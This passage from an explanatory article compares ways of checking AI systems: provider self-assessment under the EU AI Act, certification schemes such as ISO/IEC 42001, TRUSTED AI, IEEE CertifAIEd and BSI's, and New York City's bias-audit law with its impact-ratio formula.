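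Outsiders have found problems that companies did not report. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook in France showed job advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, but those for mechanics to women only 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not asked for this. France's equality regulator later ruled the pattern discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the ruling and said that its system shows advertisements to the people most interested in them.

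There are also good reasons to allow self-assessment. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers argue that outside assessment of other AI systems should start on a limited scale because existing certifiers have experience mainly with product safety. A provider also knows its system best and can repeat its tests after every update, whereas an outside audit might take longer than the model stays in use. Providers that assess themselves remain liable, since authorities can demand the documentation and impose fines. Outside assessors also have a reason to be lenient when the provider selects and pays them.

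These arguments work best for small, frequent updates. They are weaker for the first release of a system that can delay someone's income, because an error may affect thousands of people before an authority looks at the file. Publishing the bias profile would address much of Napolitano's criticism with little effort, since researchers and claimants' groups could then challenge a poorly chosen measure. It would still take an independent check to find out whether the provider had run its tests properly.

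### Certificates on offer

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks whether the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems, but doesn't measure how often a particular system fails. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly audits. An agency could hold one and still use an assistant that leaks medical details, if the agency had procedures for dealing with leaks. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

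TÜV Austria's TRUSTED AI assesses a system for a defined use, which is closer to what a claims office needs. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from the scheme's developers, says that the assessment covers performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development and data protection. The list omits fairness, unless it falls under the broad heading of responsible use. The release mentions no expiry date. In it, the scheme's managing director, Michael Weberberger, says that trust comes from verifiable evidence and not from self-assessment. His company sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

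The ethical criteria in the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™* programme are transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Robustness and effectiveness are not among its main headings. BSI, the British standards body, launched three schemes in October 2026. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that they cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models, and risk management for products.

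| Certificate | What it certifies | Which of the four requirements it names |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's process | None as a test of system behaviour |
| TRUSTED AI | A system for a defined use | Effectiveness, robustness, privacy |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Adherence to ethical criteria | Fairness, privacy |
| BSI's language-model scheme | A model's performance | Effectiveness, at least in part |

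TRUSTED AI and IEEE CertifAIEd together name all four requirements, but holding both certificates doesn't mean a system has been tested on them jointly. One assessor might approve a version of the system that removes personal details from files, while the other measures performance on a version that keeps them. Even if both examined the same version, they would not test all four requirements on the same cases. A buyer would also have to ask each certifier which changes to the system end its certificate.

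### Quality control in Britain and the United States

Nobody yet has a settled way to check the organisations that assess AI systems. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which it values at about £1 billion in 2024. Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of that market and face many barriers, and the roadmap discusses how the government could support a high-quality service.

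Part of the difficulty is that there are few agreed rules for assessors. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's official list of AI standards, shows that ISO/IEC 42006 already sets requirements for bodies that certify management systems. But as of July 2026, the international guide to designing certification schemes for AI systems and the European framework for conformity assessment were still in development. A buyer can therefore check whether an auditor of procedures followed accepted rules, but has much less to check against when a company claims to have tested a system's behaviour.

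The United States has no general federal law that requires AI systems to meet the four requirements. NIST's framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify systems against it. Existing laws on discrimination, lending and consumer protection still apply, but authorities mostly enforce them after harm has occurred. Some local rules require tests in advance. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates, for each sex and ethnic group,

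impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

The CV tool that recommended 45% of one group and 24% of another would have a ratio of 0.53 for the second group. The employer has to publish a summary, which gives applicants more information than the European bias profile. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit doesn't test whether the tool selects good employees, protects applicants' data or resists a hidden instruction in a CV.
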